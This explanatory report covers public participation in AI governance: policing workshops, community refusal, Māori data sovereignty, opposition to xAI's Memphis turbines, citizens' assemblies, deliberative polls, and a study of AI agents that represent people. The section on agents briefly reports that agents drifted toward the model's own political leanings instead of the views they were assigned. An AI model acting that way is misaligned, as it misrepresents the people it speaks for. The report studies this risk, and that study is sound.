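The researchers acknowledge that the paper is a worked example, not a test of effectiveness. There was no comparison group, so it can't show that opening with healthcare produced better ideas than opening with the heart disease tool would have. It also can't show that all seven preconditions are necessary, since the researchers tried to meet all of them in every session. Running some groups with one precondition weakened, for example by meeting at a distant university instead of the local community centre, would start to show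 which ones are necessary.

Still, the order of the sessions probably made a difference. Someone who is first asked "How should this heart disease tool explain its results?" is unlikely to reply that doctors don't listen to her. But this order gave participants only one session to learn about AI before officials arrived. In the American housing study, homeless people gave detailed criticisms of software after looking at comic strips about it. Similar comics between the second and third Dutch sessions might have helped without taking over the discussion.

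### Grading police uses of AI

Participants can judge many systems in a day if organisers give them a narrower task. At a one-day British workshop, 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics discussed 13 uses of AI in policing, with a focus on racial bias (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*).

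The organisers divided them into six mixed groups and changed the groups at lunchtime so that nobody spent the whole day with the same dominant speaker. For each use, the groups read a plain-language sheet with a real example and its known risks. They then rated the use as low risk (use with minimal checks), medium risk (use only in certain settings, with rigorous checks) or unacceptable (do not use), and wrote down why. Not every group had time to rate every use. The table shows how many groups gave each rating to six of the 13 uses.

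| Use of AI | Low | Medium | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing public posts to gauge community feeling | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Predicting who is at risk of becoming a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |

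Every group that gave a rating rejected using AI to predict who will reoffend, but the groups were divided over using it to predict victims and to advise on investigations. According to the paper's summary, however, participants rejected all three uses outright.

Transcription produced the widest disagreement. The group that rated it low risk thought about legal compliance, data security and training, while the group that rated it unacceptable thought about a Black victim or witness whose words the software might get wrong. If low counts as 1, medium as 3 and unacceptable as 5, transcription and live facial recognition both average 3. An official who saw only these averages would not know that one group would have banned transcription, while all three groups that rated facial recognition called it medium risk.

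Participants objected to some uses because of how police might carry them out, and to others because of their purpose. They accepted crime mapping for planning, but disliked relying on arrest records, which partly reflect where police already patrol. They accepted live facial recognition for serious crime, as long as police checked the watchlist for bias. Better data would not have resolved their objections to the reoffending tool. Several participants thought that instead of predicting whether someone will reoffend, police should ask what would help that person not to, such as housing or work.

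Participants could choose "Do not use" on the worksheet, which gave the workshop a wider scope than any of the 80 projects in Delgado and colleagues' review. But this was only a rating, and the paper mentions no police force that promised to follow it. Jorgensen and colleagues say a force would be misusing their work if it cited it as support for a technology.

Half the participants worked for the police, and the organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on race. The published ratings are for whole groups, so they can't show whether officers and community representatives disagreed. Some community representatives needed encouragement to speak because they felt they lacked expertise in AI. Many of the police knew just as little but spoke up anyway. The researchers acknowledge the absence of people who think communities should oppose such tools instead of helping to assess them.

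### When a community says no

Refusal is a community's decision that an AI system should not be used, and it counts as a valid result of taking part. It can also mean declining to take part, as the people missing from the policing workshop may have done. Members of the Tatton café in Salford refused on a small scale when they opposed using generative AI to design their materials.

The basic argument for allowing refusal is that agreement means little without it. If residents can choose only between two versions of a camera system, their choice shows which version they prefer, but not whether they want cameras at all. If they can refuse, the organisation proposing the system also has a reason to make a better offer.

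The hardest objection is that a community may turn down something that would help it. Suppose 100 people in a neighbourhood have undiagnosed heart disease. Doctors at the local clinic would find 60 of them, or 80 with new software. If residents refuse the software because of an unrelated data breach, 20 people miss out on treatment. Marginalised communities often already have the worst healthcare, so they could lose the most.

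One answer is that overruling residents can also lead to missed diagnoses. If the clinic installs the software against their wishes and 25 of the 100 stop coming, doctors will find 80% of the remaining 75, which is 60 people, the same number as without the software. If more than 25 stay away, they will find fewer. But this answer depends on how many people stay away. If only five did, doctors would find 76, so respecting the refusal would leave 16 more people undiagnosed.

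Another reply is that communities can also be wrong when they accept a system, and officials rarely ask them to reconsider that decision. This is a good argument for treating accepting and refusing alike, but it doesn't help the 16 people.

The objection is strongest when some members of a community refuse on behalf of others. Thirteen people in a community centre can't speak for every patient in a city. Most Black and Asian respondents in the British survey saw chatbots as beneficial, so a small panel that rejected chatbots for them would probably be misrepresenting them. People should usually decide individually where they can. For example, a patient could decline the heart disease software while her neighbour uses it. Live facial recognition requires a group decision because a camera scans everyone who walks past. The people who would face most of the false matches have a strong claim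 to a veto, or at least to a public answer.

A refusal can also have conditions. Residents could turn the software down for a year and state what would change their minds, such as an independent trial on patients like them and proof that the clinic had fixed its data security. The clinic would then know what to do, and the residents would have to look at the evidence when it arrived. Some refusals would remain absolute because people object to the tool's purpose, as with the reoffending tool.

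Local refusal is less useful against catastrophic risk. A town can keep cameras off its streets, but if a company elsewhere builds an AI system that people can't control, the town's refusal won't protect it.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

A community can sometimes refuse an outsider's terms without giving up the technology. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves, their languages and their lands. Sloane and colleagues say it covers access, control and governance, and see it as a promising alternative to companies simply taking the data they need.

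In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases aloud, and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to develop speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language. It declined to give the recordings to outside technology companies, and created a licence based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, under which any use of the data should benefit Māori.

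Collective control allowed Māori to decide who would profit from their language, which an individual opt-out would not have done. A company could have offered to pay a few hundred speakers for their voices, and each might reasonably have accepted, but the result could have been a commercial product in a language that previous governments had punished children for speaking at school.

The example answers part of the objection to refusal, since Māori speakers got the technology anyway. But Te Hiku already had an archive, technical staff and the trust of its listeners. A tenants' group that rejects a screening tool usually can't build a better one, and even if it did, it would have no power to make landlords use it. A licence also can't stop companies from training on Māori speech they find elsewhere online.

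### Residents against xAI's turbines

No one consulted people in south Memphis, Tennessee, or gave them a chance to refuse before Elon Musk's company xAI brought its Colossus supercomputer to their area. Residents learned of it from news reports in the summer of 2024, according to MLK50 (2025), a local news organisation. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* describes Boxtown, a nearby neighbourhood, as predominantly Black, with a median income of $37,000.

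Gas turbines helped power the site, and residents worried about the exhaust. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI applied to run 15 turbines, but the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity working with opponents, hired a firm to fly over the site and found up to 35. Meanwhile, the local chamber of commerce sent residents a postcard saying that the company complied fully with all regulations, according to ProPublica.

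Opponents made little progress through official channels. In July 2025 the county granted a permit for 15 turbines. The Memphis Flyer reported that two groups appealed, including the NAACP, a large US civil-rights organisation. According to the law center's timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the county's air pollution board heard seven hours of arguments that December, then dismissed the appeals as moot. A month later, the federal environment agency stated that even temporary turbines need permits.

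By then xAI was building a second data centre, Colossus 2, in Memphis, with its power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's regulator had told the company that it needed no permits because each of the plant's turbines sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. The NAACP sued in April 2026, when it counted at least 27 turbines. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that regulators had counted 69 by July. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) puts the number without federal permits that month at 59.

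The US Justice Department sided with the company, arguing that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. A Pentagon official told the court that only four of the most advanced proprietary AI models, including xAI's chatbot Grok, could then support national-security uses. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the lawsuit.

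On 30 October 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she ruled the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and rejected xAI's argument that citizens' lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. The ruling doesn't decide the case. Residents of southern Memphis have brought a separate class action over noise and pollution, according to their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026).

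The NAACP is asking the court for pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, not for an end to xAI's AI development. The objection to refusal is therefore weaker here, because the company could keep its data centre if it paid for cleaner power. The benefits also go to the Pentagon and Grok's users across the country, while the noise and exhaust stay in the neighbourhood. City officials promised local benefits too, and a proper consultation could have tested those promises before the turbines arrived.

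Organising has brought the residents more influence than waiting for an invitation would have, but it has been slow. More than two years after they first read about Colossus, the turbines in Southaven have multiplied and no court has ordered pollution controls. The residents have also depended on national organisations with experienced lawyers, and on a law that lets citizens sue polluters. A community harmed by a secret scoring system might have neither, and it would have more trouble gathering evidence, because software can't be photographed from a plane as the turbines were.

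## Citizens' assemblies and who is represented in them

The organisers of a citizens' assembly seek out participants, whereas residents of south Memphis had to organise themselves before anyone in power took notice of them. Organisers choose members by lot, usually pay them, and ask them to hear evidence over several days and make recommendations. The lottery can reach people who would never join a campaign or attend a talk about AI, but only some of them accept the invitation.

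### Selection by lot

Choosing people by lot is called sortition, and organisers usually do it in two stages. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held in November 2025 for the French-speaking part of the country. The organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses that the national statistical office had picked at random. 734 people filled in an online questionnaire, and 177 of them said they were interested and free on all four days. The organisers then drew 40 members from the 177.

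They stratified this second draw, which means they grouped volunteers by characteristics such as age, sex and education and gave each group seats roughly in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose half of 100 volunteers have degrees, but only a third of the population does. For an assembly of 30, the organisers would draw 10 of the 50 graduates and 20 of the 50 others, so a volunteer without a degree would be twice as likely to get a seat as one with a degree.

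Without stratification, a small group can easily end up with no seats in an assembly. If organisers draw 50 people at random from the whole population, and a group makes up 4% of it, each seat has a 96% chance of going to someone outside the group. The chance that the group gets no seats is therefore 0.96 to the power 50, or about 13%. The group gets two seats on average, but has a 40% chance of getting one or none. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 61% chance of getting no seats (0.99 to the power 50).

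The Canadian province of British Columbia selected 158 people by lottery for its 2004 assembly on voting reform. None of them was Indigenous, so the organisers added two Indigenous members. Indigenous people were probably less likely than others to receive the invitation or accept it. They made up about 4% of the population, so if they had been as likely as anyone else to be selected, the chance of selecting none would have been about 1 in 600.

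Quotas set how many members an assembly has from each group the organisers think to count, but not how many belong to more than one of those groups. Suppose quotas give an assembly of 50 ten disabled members and five from an ethnic minority. If disability and ethnicity are unrelated, there is about a 31% chance that none of the five is disabled. Organisers can set quotas for combinations too, but five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, which leaves an average of fewer than two seats for each.

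### What quotas leave unfixed

Organisers can apply quotas only to people who volunteer. In Switzerland, graduates made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of those willing to give up four days. The weighted draw reduced their share to 37.5% of the assembly. But the organisers did not set targets for income or employment, and the assembly had very few unemployed members. Most members' households had enough money or more than enough.

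Members with secure jobs can still care about people without them, and this assembly proposed taxing companies whose AI causes lasting job losses. But none of its proposals mentions biased automated decisions, even though half the people who answered the questionnaire were very or extremely concerned about them. A member whose benefits had stopped because of a risk score might have added a proposal on the subject.

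People from marginalised groups can also be included in an assembly but have little influence on its decisions. If 50 members vote on live facial recognition and only the two from the most exposed group object, the assembly could approve it by 48 votes to two, and a newspaper could then report that a diverse assembly backed it.

Two homeless people in an assembly of 50 may not get to explain their objection either. The political scientists Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker published an experiment in 2012 in which groups of five discussed how to share out income. They varied the number of women and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. Under majority rule, women spoke less than men when men outnumbered them. The gap disappeared when there were many women, or when there were few but the group had to agree unanimously. This is good evidence that numbers and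 voting rules affect who speaks, although the two homeless people may face more obstacles to speaking than the women in those groups did.

### The Liverpool Residents' Assembly

Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation* (2025) describes an assembly on data and AI in north-west England. A local health service data programme, a University of Liverpool research group and the combined authority, which covers the region's six council areas, convened it. The Cooperative, which works on public uses of local data, ran the assembly over four days in March 2025.

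The members were asked what would make data and AI innovation in the region trustworthy and beneficial, and how residents, policymakers and experts should work together to achieve it. The wording assumes some innovation will go ahead. Members could set limits on it, but nobody asked them whether a particular system should exist.

*Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (Beckett and Fryer-Smith, 2025) describes an assembly whose organisers began recruitment by writing to randomly chosen households. The report gives the number of households as 21,000 in one place and 10,000 in another. The organisers selected 59 residents and came within three people of their targets for sex, age, ethnicity, disability, qualifications and council area. Disabled people and people from ethnic minorities were overrepresented among the volunteers, which should make organisers cautious about calling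 them hard to reach. People without qualifications and people who knew little about AI were not overrepresented. Only five people who had never heard of AI responded to the invitation, and four of them declined to take part after further discussion.

The organisers tried to fill this gap with quotations from people at smaller events the year before. The group could learn about a worry from a quotation, but the person quoted couldn't answer questions or object if the group misunderstood it.

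On the first day, the three bodies that would later sign the results presented their work, and an expert introduced AI. Members then visited four stalls about local projects. The second day, run by the consultancy Careful Industries, was meant to cover risks, but only half the tables spent much time on them. The organisers added a presentation on harms on the third day, but many members had already formed a favourable view by then. One member said the first day felt "almost like trying to convince us". At least one facilitator also encouraged a table to be positive. Most members who gave a view at both the start and end of the assembly became more positive about AI, and the order of the evidence may be part of the reason.

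Members then wrote about 80 principles. The chair grouped and cut these to about 40 over lunch on the last day, and then to 22, which members ranked individually. Some members did not understand how their 80 had become 22. A small group can lose its point at this stage without anyone voting against it, because a chair merging similar ideas in a hurry will tend to keep the common ones. For example, members had discussed limiting the use of data to the purpose for which an organisation collected it, but the final charter doesn't explicitly include this limit. A benefits claimant whose medical records might end up in a fraud score would probably have wanted that principle.

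The finished charter has 11 principles. Leeming lists their headings, which include privacy, security, governance, oversight and "balanced innovation". According to the University of Liverpool's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter*, every project should declare who is responsible for it, and organisations should involve affected communities throughout a project's life. These two provisions are useful because residents could check whether an organisation had followed them, whereas it would be harder to prove that a project was not "trustworthy".

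All three convening bodies signed letters promising to adopt the principles, a commitment many assemblies don't get, but nobody enforces it. Of the 31 members who answered the last survey, 25 believed the charter would have an impact, while one thought the lack of tangible targets made it unenforceable. Beckett and Fryer-Smith also saw early signs that some organisations might adopt only the parts they liked.

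The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that the British government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. Such an assembly could at least return to earlier issues and check on them.

### Seats, separate meetings, facilitators and pay

EU-CIEMBLY, a research project funded by the European Union, is trying to make assemblies work better for people who face several disadvantages at once. In a policy brief, the project warns that assemblies which ignore such combinations may reinforce existing inequalities, according to CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026). The project designed three pilots. In Colchester, England, affected communities helped set the agenda from the start. A national pilot focuses on recruitment and content, and a third brings together people from across Europe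 who are deeply affected by insecure housing. CORDIS describes the designs but reports no results, so the brief is more useful for design ideas than as evidence that they work.

The simplest remedy is to give a small group more seats than its share of the population. Liverpool slightly over-represented people of colour but spread them across eight tables, which some people thought looked tokenistic. Suppose an assembly of 50 sits at ten tables of five. A group with 4% of the population would proportionally get two seats, and its two members could sit together. With six seats, the group could have a majority at two tables, which the 2012 experiment suggests would help its members speak. But it would then have 12% of the votes, which an assembly that claims to mirror the public would need to justify.

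In enclave deliberation, members of a disadvantaged group discuss an issue among themselves, often before they join everyone else. For example, deaf members of an assembly on AI in hiring could meet for an evening with interpreters to decide which two demands matter most to them. They would still have few votes, but would arrive with a prepared case and know that others shared it.

The usual worry is that people who agree with one another become more extreme when they deliberate together, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called group polarisation. Karpowitz, with Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond, argued in 2009 that this need not happen. They presented case studies in which disadvantaged people deliberated separately, considered a range of views, and persuaded outsiders to take their conclusions seriously. The case studies show that the method can work, but they don't show how often it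 works better than a mixed assembly. EU-CIEMBLY's housing pilot uses this model for a whole assembly, so it may produce a clearer account of what badly housed people want, but its members don't have to persuade homeowners.

Good facilitators can bring in quiet members and stop others from dominating. Liverpool held several preparation sessions for its facilitators, but they still varied widely. Some had trouble controlling their groups, and some tables never finished the lists of principles they were meant to write. EU-CIEMBLY's approach trains facilitators to value different ways of communicating, notice who holds power in the room, and examine their own assumptions. This sounds sensible, particularly for members who make their points through stories instead of arguments, but Liverpool's experience suggests a few preparation sessions may not be enough.

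Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to find out whether facilitation worked. In Liverpool, 51 of 52 members agreed that everyone had had their say, and one strongly disagreed. That is an excellent result on average, but the survey would look the same if the assembly had talked over only one or two people. Organisers could instead time how long each person speaks, or trace which members' ideas reach the final report.

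Paying for people's time and practical needs has the most direct effect on who can come. The Liverpool organisers paid members, sent the first payment before the first meeting so that nobody had to cover their own bus fare, wrote letters to employers, and provided a prayer room because the assembly fell during Ramadan. A couple of members said the payment was high enough that they would have considered taking time off work. But the organisers could not afford Easy Read materials or sign language interpretation. They considered a crèche, but no members needed one because parents had left their children with relatives or made other arrangements. Parents without such help may have thrown away the invitation in January, so invitations need to promise childcare to reach them.

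Pay and practical support should probably come first, because the other remedies don't help people who never attend. None of these remedies prevents two people from being outvoted, but a minority report would cost almost nothing and would let the two explain in their own words why they objected to the cameras.

### The Citizens' Track on AI

A local assembly, like a local refusal, has little influence over AI companies elsewhere. The Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition of research and campaign groups, is trying to connect local discussions to international decisions. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, a British organisation that wants communities to have more say over data. Davies describes three formats and tried out the shortest in Randwick.

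| Format | Length | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community conversation | 1.5 to 3 hours | Whoever accepts an open invitation | Questions and views |
| Community assembly | 4 to 16 hours, over one or two days | 15 to 50 people, invited with the aim of diversity | Individual and shared views, and actions |
| Citizens' assembly | 30 to 40 hours, over four to six days | 30 to 100 people chosen by lot | A report with recommendations |

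The community assembly may suit marginalised groups best. Its organisers can invite people through a hostel or a mosque without paying for thousands of letters, and participants can learn something in a day. But organisers could also invite only people who agree with them, so readers of the results need to know who chose the participants. Combining the results of hundreds of such events would not make them representative, because the same kinds of people might stay away from all of them.

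The Track aims to get international bodies to create what Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls "docking points", where officials would hear and respond to communities' conclusions. Its main target is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries. The coalition sent a written submission beforehand and launched the Track on the sidelines, according to MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026).

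The coalition had difficulty reaching people with power. It ran a booth at a large AI exhibition in Geneva that week, but country representatives and UN decision-makers came past only occasionally, according to Connected by Data's *Reflections from an Expo Booth* (2026). A few visitors thought the "Citizens' Track" was software for tracking people's citizenship status. Participants at a planning meeting in March had already pointed out that "citizen" can exclude immigrants and refugees (Connected by Data, *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central*, 2026). A refugee who misread the name the same way as those visitors would have good reason to stay away from an assembly.

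By December 2026, the Track had a white paper, a collection of case studies and about thirty supporting organisations, but the UN had announced no commitment to it. CADE's account of the co-chairs' summary mentions cooperation with many kinds of organisations but not a citizens' track. Meanwhile, the coalition held workshops in September, and CSPO's *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a plan to write a toolkit in October for groups that want to run assemblies. The next Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, which leaves only five months to hold assemblies and persuade diplomats to make room for the results.

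Some people propose a single assembly for the whole world. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that such an assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. A global assembly suits the problem because everyone would be exposed to a loss of control over AI. It would also feel unfamiliar to people in rich countries, whose country might have no members. Britain, for example, has less than 1% of the world's population, so a simple random draw of 100 people would include nobody from Britain about 43% of the time.

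DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, is sceptical of global ones. It says that an earlier global assembly, on climate change, produced a declaration of seven one-sentence statements and had little concrete impact, and that no public authority at that level could enforce the results. It would rather start with towns and regions. Local assemblies are better suited to issues such as police cameras or welfare software, where a local authority can act on the advice, but they do less for catastrophic risk. A global assembly's recommendations on catastrophic risk could still matter if several governments promised in advance to respond to them, but so far the Track has not secured even an institution to receive them.

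### AI agents as representatives

Many people can't spare four days. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to take part in a few minutes. An AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents.

The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, recruited 746 Americans online. Participants divided a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three methods in random order, with a topic drawn at random each time:

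- They joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents playing other people.
- An agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion.
- A single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for joining in, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. The researchers say that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and joining in, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, agents closed only a little over half of the gap. Joining in and sending an agent did not differ significantly on fairness.

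"Joining in" meant talking to four machines, which is very different from sitting at a table with neighbours. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried. The study therefore can't show whether people would accept an agent in place of a seat in a real assembly.

In a separate experiment, the researchers ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented invented people, to see what gave an agent influence. They measured an agent's influence by how close the group's final budget came to what the person it represented wanted. Suppose someone wants to split the money between four priorities as 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is subtracted from 100, giving a score of 80.

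Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Honest numbers worked better than exaggerated ones. Speaking later also helped. Agents based on one of Anthropic's Claude models had more influence than those based on any of the other four models.

Agents have some advantages for people with few digital skills. An agent could interview someone by telephone, in her own language, after her children are asleep. She wouldn't have to travel, read slides or speak in front of graduates. In the experiment, agents sent one message per round under aliases, so nobody could interrupt them or judge them by their accent. One participant found it hard to keep up with the bots when joining in directly, and someone who rarely uses a computer would probably find it harder. An agent could also represent her in ten consultations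 a year that she might otherwise miss.

But the same system could make existing inequalities worse. An experienced user would learn to tell an agent to be stubborn and give figures, while a polite newcomer might ask hers to be reasonable and have less influence as a result. If people brought their own agents, those who could afford the best model might also have more influence. Anthis and colleagues recognise the risk of manipulation, and 80% of their participants were at least moderately worried about it. Organisers could reduce these advantages by giving every agent the same model, manner and message length, and by randomising the speaking order. The interviews would be harder to equalise, because someone who gives very short answers provides her agent with little information.

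Agents may distort unusual views the most. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings during a debate. An agent speaking for a woman like D.K. might drift in the same way and turn her specific complaint about captions into a general request for accessibility. She would have to read the discussion to notice, and people with little time or digital skill are unlikely to read long transcripts.

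If an agent took her place, she would also miss what people gain by being there. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* argues that deliberation strengthens people's abilities as citizens. One Liverpool member, who had never done anything like it before, said that having to give opinions had made them more confident. A council that could collect 500 agents' opinions in an afternoon might also stop paying for a hall, interpreters and childcare. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation, thinks AI can make participation more accessible, but only if it helps governments listen and doesn't replace democratic judgment.

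Agents look more useful for representing people who would otherwise have no say than for replacing assembly members. Even that is a guess, because everyone in the experiment already used an online survey platform, and people with more experience of AI were more satisfied with all three methods. A better trial could start with the members of a lunch club. An agent would interview half of them by telephone, and a trained person would interview the rest. Afterwards, someone would read each member what their representative had said and ask what was wrong or missing.

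## What engagement changes

A session on AI can change five things: what participants know, what opinions they hold, how confident they feel about judging or discussing AI, what they do, and what people in power decide. Changing one doesn't guarantee changing the others. For example, someone can learn how a benefits office's software works, and come to dislike it, without ever appealing a decision.

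Most studies measure knowledge and opinions, because organisers can ask about both before participants leave. Few follow people long enough to see what they do afterwards.

### A talk about extinction at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterwards.

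*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed attendees on how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The two figures differ because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median is the middle person's answer, so it can only jump from one of these midpoints to another. If five people answer 12.5%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 87.5%, the median and the mean are both 50%. If only the middle person moves up one range, the median jumps to 70% while the mean rises to 54%. At Harvard, 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times,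 29 went up and six went down, so a rise of about six points is a fairer summary than a rise of 20.

Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds might have felt that they had known very little before.

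The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but some people may have given the answer they thought the event called for, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise this explains. A useful comparison would be a similar audience that spent the same hour with a speaker who thinks extinction unlikely. If their estimates fell by six points, the Harvard result would be better evidence of how persuasive speakers are than of how well people had assessed the risk.

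Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The paper discloses most of its limits, but an outside evaluator might have put the mean in the summary instead of the median.

The audience was also unusual. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, a tenth of what the Harvard audience gave before the talk. The assumption about unimpeded companies may explain part of the difference, but people already worried about AI were probably more likely to come. The organisers publicised the event mainly to Harvard staff and students and to a bookshop's mailing list. They asked attendees about their jobs but not their income or ethnicity, so the study provides almost no evidence about marginalised communities.

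### Deliberative polls on AI

Deliberative polls are better evidence because they try to recruit a cross-section of the public and often include a comparison group. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what people would think if they had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Organisers survey a sample of the public and send participants balanced briefing materials. Participants alternate between discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts with competing views, and then take the survey again.

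Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these polls with Meta, which owns Facebook. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one from October 2023, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots online over a weekend. Another 1,108 people only answered the surveys. The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or produce false information, rose by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the country. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points.

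Opinions on specific proposals moved less. Among the Americans, four of 36 opinions changed significantly more in the group that deliberated than in the group that did not, and about two would be expected to do so by chance. Spain had eleven such changes, so the same programme can have different effects in different places.

About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in a second forum in 2024 (Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*). In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) tested their knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which are more informative than the self-ratings used at the Manchester roadshows.

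| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What is frontier AI? | 51% | 79% |
| What are AI wearables? | 46% | 60% |
| What is a hallucination? | 38% | 55% |
| How do AI models learn? | 40% | 47% |
| What data do language models use? | 12% | 13% |

Participants learned what the words mean but little about how the systems work. Nobody asked them what they could do if a system treated them unfairly. Knowing that would matter more to someone like D.K. than a definition of frontier AI.

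The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38% to 47%, while support for having no rules on AI glasses in public places fell from 36% to 24%. People can therefore become more positive about a technology and more supportive of regulating it over the same weekend. The lab also surveyed a control group before and after this forum, but its report compares the two groups' answers only from before it, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from deliberating.

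A smaller Norwegian poll has the best design. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked whether the government should use AI to help decide where refugees live, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and who gets parole. The researchers divided 207 people into two groups, one to discuss these uses of AI and the other to discuss carbon capture. The event lasted five hours (Arnesen, *Enhancing public sector AI*). Because both groups deliberated, comparing them removes any effect of simply spending a day in serious discussion with strangers.

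The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), reports that average support for using AI in parole decisions rose from 3.58 to 4.49 on a seven-point scale among people who discussed AI. Among people who discussed carbon dioxide, it fell from 3.49 to 3.42. The difference between the two changes, almost one point, is the effect of discussing AI. The effects on support for the other two uses were only slightly smaller. Participants also thought they knew more about AI afterwards, but the researchers did not test their knowledge.

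The poll took place in June and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Many people now have firmer opinions about AI, so the same discussion might change their views less.

### Who took part in the studies

| Study | Place and year | What it recorded about marginalised people |
|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | Harvard, 2026 | Jobs, but not income, ethnicity or disability |
| Chang and colleagues | Four countries, 2023 | About 11 of the 393 Americans had only primary education or less |
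| Stanford CDDRL | Five countries, 2024 | A range of education levels, but discussions only in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic |
| Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab | United States, 2025 | About 14 of 319 people had not finished high school |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Norway, 2022 | 32 of 206 people were born abroad |

The polls included some marginalised people, but usually too few to show how deliberation affected them. Chang and colleagues found that the least educated Americans agreed less than everyone else with almost every proposal about chatbots. But that group had about 11 people, so two or three people with strong opinions could have produced much of the gap.

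In the 2025 forum, views differed significantly by education on one proposal before deliberation and on seven afterwards. People who had not finished high school gave an average of 1.1 out of 10 to the idea that companies should decide how people use AI glasses in public, while high school graduates gave it 4.1. Discussion may have helped the least educated people work out what they disliked, or a handful of them may have happened to be very suspicious of companies. The evidence is weak, because the researchers found no significant differences when they compared the education groups in pairs. The number of proposals on which urban, suburban and rural participants differed significantly fell from ten to two.

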